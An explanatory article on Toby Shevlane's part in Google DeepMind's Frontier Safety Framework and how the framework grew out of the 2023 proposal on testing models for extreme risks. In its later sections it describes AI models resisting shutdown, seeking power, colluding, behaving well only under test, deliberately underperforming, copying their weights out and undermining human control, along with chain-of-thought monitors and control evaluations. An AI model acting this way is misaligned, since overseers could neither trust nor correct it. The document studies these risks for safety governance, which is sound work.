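# Toby Shevlane's role in Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework

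## What is the Frontier Safety Framework, and why is Shevlane's name connected with it?

The Frontier Safety Framework is a set of rules that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote for its most capable models. The rules cover how the company looks for capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as the ability to help an amateur develop a biological weapon, and what it does when a model comes close to having one. Google DeepMind published version 1.0 on 17 May 2024 and has replaced it three times, most recently with version 3.1 on 17 April 2026.

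Toby Shevlane, a researcher at Google DeepMind in 2023, contributed to version 1.0 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, but the company has not specified what he contributed. In the acknowledgements, he is one of 26 people thanked for contributions, and is not among the eight credited with developing the framework. The main text also links to a proposal for testing AI models that he had put forward a year earlier.

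Shevlane describes himself on his personal page as a research scientist on Google DeepMind's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Strategy & Governance team, with a first degree in law and an Oxford doctorate on the risks of AI proliferation. He has since left the company and co-founded Mantic, a forecasting start-up (Tech.eu, *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth*, 2025). He was lead author of the May 2023 proposal, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which argued that developers should test both whether a model can cause extreme harm (a dangerous capability evaluation) and whether it is inclined to (an alignment evaluation).

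Shevlane alone signed the company's blog post on that paper, *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (2023). Version 1.0 of the framework links to this post from the page where it introduces its own "early warning evaluations". In the launch announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) also wrote that the framework builds on the company's research on evaluating critical capabilities. The link to Shevlane's post is decent evidence that the people who drafted the framework had it in mind, but it doesn't show who wrote any particular rule.

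### The thresholds

Google DeepMind presented version 1.0 of the framework as a first attempt at Responsible Capability Scaling, an approach in use from 2023 in which a developer ties its safeguards to the capability levels its models reach. The developer decides in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and how to respond if a model has them, and tests its models for them. Google DeepMind was not the first to publish such a plan. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, advised on the framework. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists the framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as the three detailed policies that existed before sixteen companies made safety commitments at the Seoul summit of May 2024.

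Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the framework's central term, as "capability levels at which, absent mitigation measures, models may pose heightened risk". To set a CCL, the company identifies the main paths through which a model could cause harm in a high-risk domain. It then sets the threshold at the minimum capability a model would need to play its part in such a path.

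Biology is the clearest example of this reasoning. Many biological agents could do significant harm, but most non-experts cannot use them because they don't know which agents are dangerous or how to obtain and misuse them. A model could therefore enable harm by filling these gaps, for instance by suggesting plausible attack strategies or giving detailed instructions. A model reaches the corresponding CCL when it gives a non-expert significantly more help of this kind than they could get by other means.

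Version 1.0 has seven CCLs in four domains:

| Domain | CCL | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy level 1 | Acquire resources on its own and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware |
| Biosecurity | Bio amateur enablement level 1 | Significantly help a non-expert to develop a known biological threat |
| Biosecurity | Bio expert enablement level 1 | Significantly help an expert (PhD or above) to develop a novel threat that could lead to a high-severity incident |
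| Cybersecurity | Cyber autonomy level 1 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber enablement level 1 | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure |
| Machine learning R&D | Machine Learning R&D level 1 | Significantly accelerate AI research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
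| Machine learning R&D | Machine Learning R&D level 2 | Fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

The cyber autonomy threshold covers attacks that people with limited skills can already carry out against poorly defended organisations. The company worries that automation would make such attacks cheap and let attackers run them at scale. The machine learning thresholds cover models that speed up AI research. Speeding up research does no damage in itself, but in the wrong hands such a model could help someone build a second one with the capabilities in the other rows. At level 2, the company is concerned that anyone with enough computing power could quickly pass all the other thresholds.

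In version 1.0, even the autonomy threshold is about the risk of people misusing a model that can act independently over long periods. The company leaves the risk of a model acting against its operators to future versions.

The wording leaves a lot to judgement. Three of the seven definitions depend largely on the word "significantly", and only one of them gives a number, the threefold speed-up, which is offered as an example. The thresholds are stricter than they look, though, because the company defines a model's capabilities as everything the model could do after any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and scaffolding (software around the model that lets it use tools or work through long tasks). A model that fails at a task without these additions may therefore still count as capable of it.

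### When the company tests, and the safety buffer

A test that only detects a CCL once a model has reached it would come too late, since safeguards take time to build. Google DeepMind therefore planned early warning evaluations, tests that a model should pass before it reaches the threshold. (A pass is bad news here: it means that the model has shown enough of the dangerous capability to set off the alert.)

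The company aimed to run these tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute combines model size, the amount of training data, algorithmic progress and computing power. It is more useful than a count of computing operations because a better algorithm can produce a more capable model from the same hardware. The company roughly estimated that six times the effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. The three-month rule accounts for fine-tuning, which can improve a model without making it larger.

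A model improves between tests without being checked against the thresholds, so each test has to leave a buffer that lasts until the next one. A footnote requires the company to be confident that a model will pass the early warning evaluations before it is within a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the CCL. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also describes the buffer as at least 6x.

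An example with invented numbers makes this easier to see. Suppose that a CCL lies at 36 units of effective compute.

- A model at 5 units need not trigger the alert. The next test falls at 5 × 6 = 30 units, which is still below 36, so the company gets another chance to catch the model in time.
- A model at 10 units must trigger it. The next test would fall at 60 units, and by then the model would have gone past the threshold unnoticed.

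The dividing line is 36 / 6 = 6 units. More generally, if the threshold is *C* and the company tests at every *k*-fold increase, the alert must go off for any model at or above *C*/*k*.

This guarantees one alert before the threshold, but not much time to act on it. The model at 5 units may correctly set off no alert, then set one off only at its next test, at 30 units. Growing from 30 to 36 is an increase of only 1.2 times, which is small when tests are a sixfold increase apart. The company could leave itself more time by testing more often or by making the evaluations easier to pass, so that the alert goes off at 2 or 3 units instead of 6. Version 1.0 allows for this, since it calls for an "adequate" buffer, but the only figure it gives for the buffer is the testing interval.

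In practice, nobody knows in advance that the threshold lies at 36, so the company has to estimate the distance from how the model does on tasks short of the dangerous one. Dragan and colleagues describe early work on this by the company's Frontier Safety Team, which had tried out ways of measuring how close a model is to succeeding at a task it currently fails, and had collected predictions about future capabilities from expert forecasters. They say these mechanisms could form a future early warning system. So in May 2024 the buffer was a design requirement, and the tests that would meet it had yet to be developed.

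### What happens after an alert

When a model passes a set of early warning evaluations, the company draws up a response plan based on its analysis of the CCL, the test results and the setting in which it plans to deploy the model. The plan combines security mitigations, which stop people from stealing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), with deployment mitigations, which stop users from accessing its dangerous capabilities. A company needs both because anyone who has the weights may be able to remove the protections the developer trained into the model.

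The security levels run from 0 to 4. Google DeepMind roughly matches levels 1 to 4 to a scale that RAND, an American research institute, developed for protecting model weights.

- **Level 0** is ordinary industry practice, such as multi-factor authentication and basic access controls.
- **Level 1** limits access to the most valuable models, keeps models under development apart from those in production, and adds a record of each model's origin that nobody can forge (about RAND L3).
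- **Level 2** stops people outside the core research team from reaching the raw weights on their own, with exceptions for business need (L3 to L4).
- **Level 3** deals with the developers who still have such access. They may use it only through hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging (L4).
- **Level 4** puts the weights out of reach of people in general, even of several people acting together, and relies on specialised hardware to keep out well-funded attackers (L5).

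Deployment levels run from 0 to 3. At level 0, a model has the usual safety fine-tuning and filters against general misuse. At level 1, the company applies the full range of standard industry safeguards to the specific dangerous capability, and red teams (testers who play the attacker) probe them periodically. At level 2, the company first sets a target for how robust the safeguards must be, using a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low. It releases the model only after red-teaming has shown that the safeguards meet the target. This level also adds some protection against misuse by the company's own staff. Level 3 requires high confidence that nobody can reach the capability at all. The company says the technical means for that are an open research problem, so level 3 was a goal that nobody could have met in 2024.

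A model may set off the alert before the matching safeguards are ready. In that case, the company committed either to put further deployment or development on hold or to adopt additional protocols, such as more precise early warning evaluations for that CCL. The second option means that an alert does not by itself stop work. In the example above, the model at 10 units is still well short of 36, and a more precise test might show that the company can safely train it further while it prepares the safeguards.

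The company's stated aim is to have appropriate security in place before a model reaches a CCL, and appropriate safeguards in place before it deploys a model that has reached one. Security needs to come first because a thief can steal a model that the company has never released.

### What version 1.0 left open

Version 1.0 of the framework was mostly a plan when it was published. Google DeepMind called it exploratory, based it on what the company described as preliminary research, and expected it to change substantially. The framework was not yet fully in force, and the company aimed to implement it by early 2025, which it expected to be well before the risks became real. In May 2024, Dragan and colleagues judged that models at the time were not capable of posing those risks.

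The largest gap in version 1.0 is that it does not match its seven CCLs to its five security levels and four deployment levels. For example, it does not specify whether a model that can help amateurs with biological weapons needs security level 1 or level 4. The company called its deployment measures illustrative and left the mapping to future work, along with better techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Those techniques matter for the safety buffer because if testers fail to get a model's best performance out of it, the model fails an evaluation it should pass and does not trigger the alert.

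Google DeepMind revised the framework within a year. Its *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which introduced version 2.0 that February, recommended a security level for each CCL and reported that the company had built the framework into its processes for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI governance documents, now marks the original as defunct. Version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps CCLs and early warning evaluations but replaces the original testing schedule. The company now carries out its full assessment before a new model's first external deployment, and again if a later version gains enough in capability to put the earlier judgement in doubt.

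## How did the framework come about, and who is credited with it?

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of the framework almost exactly a year after Shevlane's blog post on the 2023 proposal. During that year, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI published work on the same kind of policy, the British government asked AI companies to explain their safety practices, and Google DeepMind tested its own models for dangerous capabilities. The framework drew on all of these as well as the 2023 proposal.

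### From the 2023 proposal to the UK summit

Google DeepMind was already working on the subject before the proposal. In his post of 25 May 2023, Shevlane wrote that important early work on testing models for extreme risks was under way at the company and elsewhere. According to Semafor's launch-day report, *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, the company had been working on "early warning" systems for over a year. If "over a year" is exact, that work began before Shevlane's post.

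Of the 21 people who wrote the proposal, ten worked at Google DeepMind, including Shevlane, the lead author. The other eleven included two people from OpenAI and one from Anthropic (Shevlane and colleagues, author list). Both companies later published their own scaling policies, so an idea from the proposal could have reached the framework through a competitor's policy as easily as directly.

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind says that a "broader conversation" on Responsible Capability Scaling informed the framework, and its first footnote links to four documents from that conversation:

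- METR's post of 26 September 2023 on responsible scaling policies
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy
- OpenAI's page on preparedness
- a UK government paper on safety processes

The 2023 proposal is not on this list. The link to Shevlane's post appears later, on the page about early warning evaluations. Going by the citations alone, the company took the overall design from the wider field and connected Shevlane's work with the testing.

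The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, five days before its AI Safety Summit. The document covers nine processes, beginning with responsible capability scaling. Its description of that process has much the same structure as version 1.0 of DeepMind's framework, including preparations to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready.

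The government also recommended "intentionally lower buffer thresholds", which would make a developer act before its model reached the level of real concern. The framework's safety buffer works on the same principle. Google DeepMind may have taken the idea from the government, but the government had consulted companies while preparing the paper, so they may have influenced its recommendation instead.

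### An early outline of the framework

In September 2023 the British technology secretary had asked Google DeepMind to describe its approach to seven areas of safety. In its reply, Google DeepMind (2023) reported that a "cross-functional team" was exploring safety frameworks for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), and it sketched one approach that the team was considering. The company would sort models into categories of potential risk, with recommended safeguards for each category. The process had three stages:

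1. **Before training**, the company would put a model in a category by comparing its projected performance with that of models it had already assessed, with some margin for error.
2. **During training**, it would check that the model was not doing significantly better than projected.
3. **After training**, it would apply the safeguards for that category. To relax them, a team could submit the model to an expert committee, which would look at risk evaluations, red-teaming results and other evidence.

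The 2023 sketch resembles version 1.0 but has a different default. In the sketch, a model starts with safeguards matched to its projected performance, and somebody has to make the case for loosening them. Under version 1.0, the company draws up a response plan once a model has passed a set of early warning evaluations, so much more depends on the tests working. Version 1.0 contains no explanation of the change.

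In October 2023 the company was prioritizing tests for biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion and manipulation, and autonomous replication and adaptation (a model copying itself and adjusting to new conditions without human help). By May 2024 it had dropped persuasion from its list of dangers and added machine learning R&D.

Some of the wording in the reply comes almost directly from Shevlane's blog post. Both texts list the same things that future systems might plausibly do, in the same order: cyber operations, deceiving people in dialogue, manipulating them into harmful actions, weapons, and running other high-risk AI systems. Both then mention people with malicious intentions and warn, in nearly identical words, that "failures of alignment" could lead a model to do harm that nobody intended. The company also refers to "a recent publication" in which it had argued for testing for extreme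 risks, almost certainly the 2023 proposal.

By October 2023, the company was using Shevlane's text, or a common source for both, in its official account of how it planned to manage these risks. This is stronger evidence of influence than a link. But it doesn't show that he helped write the reply, since a colleague could have copied the sentences from the blog, and the shared passages describe the dangers, not the process for dealing with them.

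### The evaluations of early 2024

In March 2024 a team at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, with Shevlane as last author. In machine learning the last author is often someone who supervised the work, although conventions vary. The company had tests, but it had still not made public commitments like those in Anthropic's policy, which linked test results to decisions about training, security and release.

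The framework supplied those rules two months later. Dragan and colleagues announced it shortly before the Seoul summit. They didn't specify which of the company's research it builds on, but the only paper they went on to describe is the one on these evaluations. They reported that the suite particularly emphasized autonomous agents built on language models, and that the company had tried it on its most advanced models.

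In a later account, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) wrote that they had "set the stage" for the evaluations with the 2023 proposal, which laid out the basic principles of dangerous capability evaluation. Together, the two statements indicate that the proposal led to the tests and the tests led to the framework. All three writers are credited on the framework, and Farquhar is also an author of the proposal, so they know the history well. But they were summarising their own achievements, and such summaries tend to make research look more planned than it was.

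Mary Phuong, another author of the proposal, was more cautious about how well the evaluations fitted the framework. In her talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, she presented the two as parts of the company's approach but called the link between the evaluations and the framework's threat models "very rough". She also said the evaluations were not yet hard enough to show when a model justified drastic action.

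Phuong's four main test categories were cybersecurity, persuasion, self-proliferation (a model keeping itself running and acquiring resources) and self-reasoning (a model working out facts about itself and its guardrails). Version 1.0 of the framework has no threshold for persuasion or self-reasoning. The evaluation work probably gave the company experience and a method for measuring how close a model is to a threshold, but it can't have supplied the full set of thresholds.

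Shevlane seems to have played a substantial part in the testing. Mantic's *The world's most accurate AI predictions* describes him as a former senior research scientist at Google DeepMind who co-led a team testing Gemini's dual-use capabilities, meaning those that people can use for good or harm. His profile in *Mantic*, an entry in Founder Lodge's start-up directory, lists his fields at Google DeepMind as language model evaluation, safety, governance and long-term strategy. Both sources are promotional, but the claim that he co-led the testing fits with his place at the end of the author list. Neither mentions the Frontier Safety Framework.

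### The Frontier Safety Team

Dragan and colleagues credit the company's Frontier Safety Team with coordinating work on the framework across departments. The team's job was to advance the science of assessing these risks and refine the framework as that knowledge improved. It had also developed the evaluation suite.

By October 2024, Frontier Safety was one half of the AGI Safety & Alignment team, and the other half worked on technical alignment research. Shah and colleagues list the team's leaders as Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, with Shane Legg as executive sponsor. All five are listed among the developers or leaders of version 1.0.

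They also say that their "small team led the Google-wide strategy in this space". By their account, Anthropic and OpenAI each had only one chatbot and one programming interface to consider, whereas Google uses its models in many products. This affected whom the team had to consult and how the company would carry out the policy. It may also explain why a small team's framework lists so many names at the end.

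Shevlane may have belonged to the Frontier Safety Team, but the evidence is indirect, and no company statement cited here gives him a position on it. His work on the evaluations makes it likely that he worked closely with the team. On his personal page, Shevlane places himself in the AGI Strategy & Governance team, but the page is undated and he could have moved. The Mantic biography refers only to a team "within the Gemini effort". Dragan and colleagues don't list the Frontier Safety Team's members, and Shah and colleagues name only the leaders of the larger group.

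Dafoe is the person most visibly connected with every stage. He was the last author of the 2023 proposal, is listed first among the framework's leaders, and signed the announcement with Anca Dragan and Helen King. The Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* gives his title as Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind. He was also the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Shevlane had worked part time before joining Google DeepMind.

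### What the acknowledgements show

The acknowledgements of version 1.0 name 41 people in three groups. Eight developed the framework: Lewis Ho, Rohin Shah, Celine Smith, Seb Farquhar, Seb Krier, Dave Orr, Max Poletto and Claudia van der Salm. They worked "under the leadership of" Dafoe, King, Tom Lue, Nicklas Lundblad, Demis Hassabis, Dragan and Legg. The company also thanks 26 people, including Shevlane, for their contributions, and mentions "input from many others". METR is the only outside organisation in the list, and the company thanks it for its expertise on Responsible Capability Scaling.

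Eight of the ten people from Google DeepMind who co-wrote the 2023 proposal appear in these credits, and six of them appear again in version 2.0, from February 2025.

| Author of the 2023 proposal | Version 1.0 (May 2024) | Version 2.0 (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Shevlane | Contributor | Not named |
| Sebastian Farquhar | Developer | Contributor |
| Mary Phuong | Contributor | Contributor |
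| Nahema Marchal | Not named | Not named |
| Lewis Ho | Developer | Developer |
| Will Hawkins | Contributor | Not named |
| Been Kim | Not named | Not named |
| Iason Gabriel | Contributor | Contributor |
| Vijay Bolina | Contributor | Contributor |
| Allan Dafoe | Leader | Leader |

The overlap is large, but one would expect many of the same names on any two documents about the severe risks of AI models, since a company has only so many people who specialise in them. The overlap does show that the people in charge of the framework didn't need Shevlane to tell them what was in the proposal. Ho, Farquhar and Dafoe had all helped to write it, and any of them could have brought its ideas into the framework without Shevlane drafting any of the text.

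Google DeepMind credits the people who developed the framework separately from those who contributed to it, and it lists Shevlane among the contributors. This is good evidence that he wasn't one of the main drafters, but weak evidence of how much he did, because the company doesn't define a contribution. Someone who designed tests that shaped several thresholds would get the same credit as someone who commented on a draft.

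Shevlane is listed 23rd of the 26 contributors, but the list is alphabetical, so his position doesn't indicate his role. The order of the developers may mean more. Ho, Shah and Smith come first, followed by five others in a new alphabetical sequence starting with Farquhar, which suggests that the first three were a core group. Ho also comes first among the developers of version 2.0, whose names aren't in alphabetical order. Ho is probably the closest thing the framework has to a lead author, though the company doesn't use that term for anyone.

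### Shevlane's absence from version 2.0

In the acknowledgements of version 2.0, Google DeepMind names five developers, nine leaders and 33 people who made "substantial contributions", but not Shevlane. His absence does not necessarily mean that his part in the original was minor or that the company had moved away from his ideas.

Shevlane had probably left Google DeepMind by the time his former colleagues were finishing version 2.0. Mantic says that it was founded in 2024 and that Shevlane spent two and a half years at Google DeepMind before that. It doesn't give the month he left, so he may even have left before version 1.0 came out in May 2024.

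His absence is also unremarkable. Half of the 26 contributors to version 1.0 are missing from version 2.0, including Hawkins, his co-author on the 2023 proposal, and Matthew Aitchison, a research engineer who has since joined Mantic. Two of the original eight developers, Orr and Poletto, are missing as well. Others moved between groups. Joslyn Barnhart went from contributor to developer, Jennifer Beroshi from contributor to leader, and Farquhar and Krier from developer to contributor. The company evidently made a new list of the people who worked on version 2.0.

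Version 2.0 keeps one connection with Shevlane. The page on early warning evaluations still links to his May 2023 blog post.

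## How much of the 2023 proposal is in the framework?

In both the 2023 proposal and version 1.0 of the framework, the developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities early, then uses the results to decide how to train, release and protect it. Four of the proposal's nine capabilities have close counterparts among the CCLs. But Google DeepMind left out alignment evaluations and didn't firmly commit to outside scrutiny. Most of what makes version 1.0 a usable set of rules isn't in the proposal.

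### The argument of the proposal

Shevlane and colleagues started from the fact that developers don't choose everything a general-purpose model learns. Models pick up abilities in training that nobody planned, and some of these may be harmful, so a developer has to go looking for them. Developers already tested for problems such as racial bias and false statements. The proposal was to extend this testing to "extreme" risks, which the authors illustrated with tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They also included severe political disruption, such as a war between states. (Version 1.0 has no comparable figures for the "severe" risks it covers.)

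A dangerous capability causes harm only if someone misuses it or the model itself uses it harmfully. The 2023 proposal therefore called for developers to run both dangerous capability evaluations and alignment evaluations. Alignment evaluations would check, for instance, whether a model seeks power, resists shutdown or colludes with other AI systems against people.

They connected the two with a rule of thumb. A developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, *assuming* someone misuses it or it is misaligned. To release such a model, the developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence from alignment evaluations that the model behaves as intended.

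The results would then feed into four kinds of decision:

- whether and how to train a new model, including whether to delay a training run or pause one already under way
- whether, when and how to deploy a model, with access widening as evidence of its safety builds up
- what to report to regulators, other developers and researchers
- how to secure the model against outsiders, against the company's own staff and against the model itself

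Finally, the authors advised developers to "craft internal policies" for running the tests, reporting the results and responding to them. The Frontier Safety Framework is such a policy, so in a broad sense Google DeepMind did what its researchers had recommended. But the advice is general enough that Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies fit it too.

### The nine capabilities

The proposal has a list of nine dangerous capabilities, which the authors called non-exhaustive.

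| Capability in the 2023 proposal | Version 1.0 | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Two cybersecurity CCLs | A single cyber CCL from 3.0 |
| Deception | None | Partly covered by "stealth" from 2.0 |
| Persuasion and manipulation | None | Harmful manipulation CCL from 3.0 |
| Political strategy | None | None |
| Weapons acquisition | Two biosecurity CCLs | Chemical, radiological and nuclear threats added in 2.0 |
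| Long-horizon planning | No CCL, but part of the definition of autonomy | No CCL |
| AI development | Two machine learning R&D CCLs | Kept, with new definitions |
| Situational awareness | None | Part of a threshold from 2.0 |
| Self-proliferation | Autonomy CCL | Autonomy domain removed in 2.0 |

Self-proliferation is the closest match. Shevlane and colleagues describe a model that earns money, buys cloud computing with it and runs many other AI systems, much like the model in the autonomy CCL. The 2023 entry also covers a model that breaks out of its environment or copies its weights elsewhere. The CCL includes neither, probably because version 1.0 treats autonomy as something that people might misuse.

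On AI development, the proposal distinguishes between a model that builds AI systems from scratch and one that makes human developers much more productive. The framework's two machine learning CCLs divide the subject in roughly the same way.

The other two matches are looser. The weapons entry covers weapons of any kind, while version 1.0 has thresholds only for biology. Google DeepMind said it was already testing for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks and might add them to the framework. The cyber entry includes a coding assistant that plants subtle bugs for later exploitation, which neither cybersecurity CCL mentions.

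The overlap of four out of nine may overstate how much the framework took from the proposal, because cyberattacks and biological weapons would be on almost anyone's list. Self-proliferation could also have come from METR, which advised Google DeepMind on the framework. The proposal itself credits METR, then called ARC Evals, with building tests for self-proliferation.

The omissions are partly explained by the focus on misuse. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it, mainly matters if the model might evade oversight. Persuasion and political strategy are harder to explain, since people could misuse both, and version 1.0 contains no reason for leaving them out. (One of the authors' examples of political strategy was a model that does well in forecasting competitions on world affairs, which is close to what Shevlane's company Mantic now works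 on.)

### From test results to decisions

Both documents use weaker models to warn about stronger ones. Under the proposal, a developer would test its earlier and smaller models before a large training run, forecast what the planned model could do, and keep testing at "regular intervals" during the run. The proposal also called for tests of widely varying difficulty, so that researchers could follow a model's progress towards "possible danger thresholds".

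The 2023 proposal didn't define any of those thresholds or say how long a testing interval should be, so a developer who followed it wouldn't know at what point it had to stop. The main additions in version 1.0 are the CCLs, the sixfold testing interval and the safety buffer, which fill these gaps. They turn a recommendation to look ahead into a rule specific enough to tell whether a company has broken it.

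The proposal does warn that some capabilities emerge only at greater scale, which makes forecasts from smaller models unreliable. This warning applies to the rule, because a sixfold buffer helps only if the model shows some sign of the capability while inside it. If the capability appears abruptly, a model could show no sign of it in any early warning evaluation and still reach the CCL before the next round of tests.

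The two texts also differ in what a company should do about a bad result. Shevlane and colleagues treated avoiding training a model dangerous and misaligned enough to pose extreme risk as the first line of defence. A developer with worrying results could study how the problem arose, change the data or training methods, or train a smaller model instead. Version 1.0 allows for a halt in development, but most of its detail concerns the safeguards Google DeepMind plans to have ready when it builds models that reach a CCL, as it expects to.

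The framework's protections go well beyond the proposal, which lists security measures but does not grade them. One measure requires two people to authorise any change to the systems used to develop and run a model, which is similar in spirit to the framework's restrictions on individual access to model weights.

Version 1.0 sets thresholds, tests for when models reach them, and plans safeguards in advance. These parts look much more like the scaling policies of late 2023 than like Shevlane's paper, and they are the core of the approach called Responsible Capability Scaling. Google DeepMind changed the references in its footnote on that approach in every later version, but never added the 2023 proposal.

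### Alignment evaluations and outside scrutiny

Version 1.0 keeps the first half of the proposal's rule of thumb by basing each critical capability level (CCL) on what a model can do, not on how likely misuse is. It omits the second half, in which the developer gathers evidence that the model is aligned. Google DeepMind said only that covering misaligned AI in future might require new evaluations and controls.

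A likely reason is that alignment evaluations are hard to build. In the proposal, Shevlane and colleagues expected them to be the hardest kind, because the tester needs assurance about behaviour in a very wide range of situations. A model's statement that it doesn't object to being shut down is no evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown. A model that understands its situation could also behave well only during tests. It is easier to write a rule about a capability, because one successful demonstration shows that a model has it.

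Google DeepMind also committed to less outside scrutiny than the 2023 proposal recommended. The proposal called for models to be tested by their developer, external researchers and independent auditors. It suggested that an auditor or regulator might eventually have to approve risky training runs, and it called on policymakers to make external audits mandatory. It also recommended that developers consider reporting worrying results and share their risk assessments before a release.

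In version 1.0, the company was only "exploring" when to alert outside bodies and how to involve independent third parties. The 2023 proposal offers some support for this caution. It warns that test results could tip off competitors and make them rush their own releases, and that published test materials could help people who want to build dangerous models. But its answer is to limit what developers share. One option is to report when a model passes certain capability thresholds and leave the details until deployment. Version 1.0 has a similar idea, alerting outsiders when a model meets an evaluation threshold, but only as something to look into.

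### The link to Shevlane's post

The framework's only direct reference to this work is the link to Shevlane's blog post in versions 1.0 and 2.0. The link text is most likely "early warning evaluations", which appears on the linking page in both versions and closely matches the post's title.

If so, the link fits the comparison, since early warning is the part of the process the two texts most clearly share. The link is unexplained, though, and could be an acknowledgement of the idea's source or just a suggestion for further reading.

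Google DeepMind removed the link in version 3.0 but kept the term. It also removed the acknowledgements, so the missing link is not necessarily a judgement on Shevlane's work.

### What returned in later versions

Situational awareness came back first. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind added a section on deceptive alignment, by which it meant the risk of an AI system deliberately undermining human control. The section has two thresholds for instrumental reasoning, roughly the ability to work out what steps would serve a goal:

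1. At level 1, a model has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out its significantly undermining human control. The safeguard is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning.
2. At level 2, the company can't rule this out even with the monitor in place. It had no safeguard for this level and described the problem as one it was researching.

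The company would measure whether a model *could* undermine control, then test the monitor in exercises called control evaluations. This is still not an alignment evaluation. Shevlane and his co-authors had wanted developers to find out whether a model is trying to get around safeguards, but the company doesn't need to know this, because its safeguards have to work even if the model is.

Version 2.0 also removed two parts of the original. It dropped the autonomy domain because the new section covered most of that domain's advanced risks and, as a misuse risk, autonomy seemed to need no special deployment safeguards. It also replaced the sixfold testing interval with an intention to test "regularly", which is about as specific as the 2023 proposal. The company said that it might use external evaluators and that it aimed to inform governments if a model reached a CCL and posed an unmitigated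 and material risk to public safety.

Manipulation returned in September 2025, when Google DeepMind added a CCL in version 3.0 for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, reasonably resulting in severe harm. The company called the threshold exploratory.

Version 3.0 moved closer to the proposal in two less visible ways. The 2023 proposal had suggested testing some models before a company uses them internally, for instance as coding assistants for its own researchers. Google DeepMind now required a safety case before large-scale internal use of a model that had reached a machine learning R&D threshold. The safety case could also draw on how the model tends to behave (its propensities). But the company labelled the section on misalignment "illustrative only" and gave no criteria for deciding whether that risk was acceptable.

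In version 3.1, Google DeepMind replaced that section with firmer provisions based on Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the CCLs and mark a risk of significant but not severe harm. One level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, and is almost word for word the old instrumental reasoning level 1. Once a model reaches this second level, the company commits to periodically assessing the misalignment risk, and may take the model's "alignment propensities" into account. It may also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

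This is the closest the framework has come to the second kind of test in the 2023 proposal, but it still falls short because the company doesn't specify how it would measure those tendencies.

Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for the three misuse CCLs to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. The company still doesn't specify when or how it would involve external experts, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

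Version 3.1 of the framework was still current on 23 September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. Google DeepMind's testing may have moved closer to the 2023 proposal than its rules have. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, includes a separate alignment assessment and sections on independent external testing and on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. The 2023 authors had said evaluations would eventually need to rule out that behaviour.

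### Did the proposal cause the later changes?

By 2026 the framework covered more of the proposal's list than it had in 2024, apart from self-proliferation. This resemblance alone doesn't show that Google DeepMind was gradually carrying out Shevlane's plan, because it could have other causes.

The 2023 proposal lists nine capabilities, from cyberattacks to long-term planning, so almost any new threshold would match one of them. Some of its ideas also came from elsewhere. The authors cited earlier alignment research to explain why situational awareness would help a misaligned model, and anyone at the company could have read that research.

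The new CCL for manipulation has a more direct explanation. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that it builds on the company's own research into how generative AI manipulates people. Some of that research was already under way when the proposal came out, since the proposal mentions manipulation projects at Google DeepMind, including a game led by Mary Phuong in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. The proposal and the later CCL could therefore both have grown out of the company's research, without one causing the other.

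Models had also become more capable, other companies had revised their policies, and governments had begun to regulate AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI review treats part of version 3.1 as Google's way of meeting its legal obligations. Google might therefore have added thresholds for manipulation and loss of control even without the 2023 paper.

An explicit citation would be better evidence of influence, as would a feature unlikely to have come from anywhere but the proposal. The later versions contain little of either. Political strategy, probably the most unusual item on the list, never became a threshold. Situational awareness did, but with a different definition. Shevlane and colleagues emphasised whether a model can tell training, testing and deployment apart and what it knows about itself. The company's definition is about discovering and using details of the setting in which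 the model is deployed. By the time manipulation appeared in the framework, the link to Shevlane's post had gone.

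## What did outsiders make of the framework?

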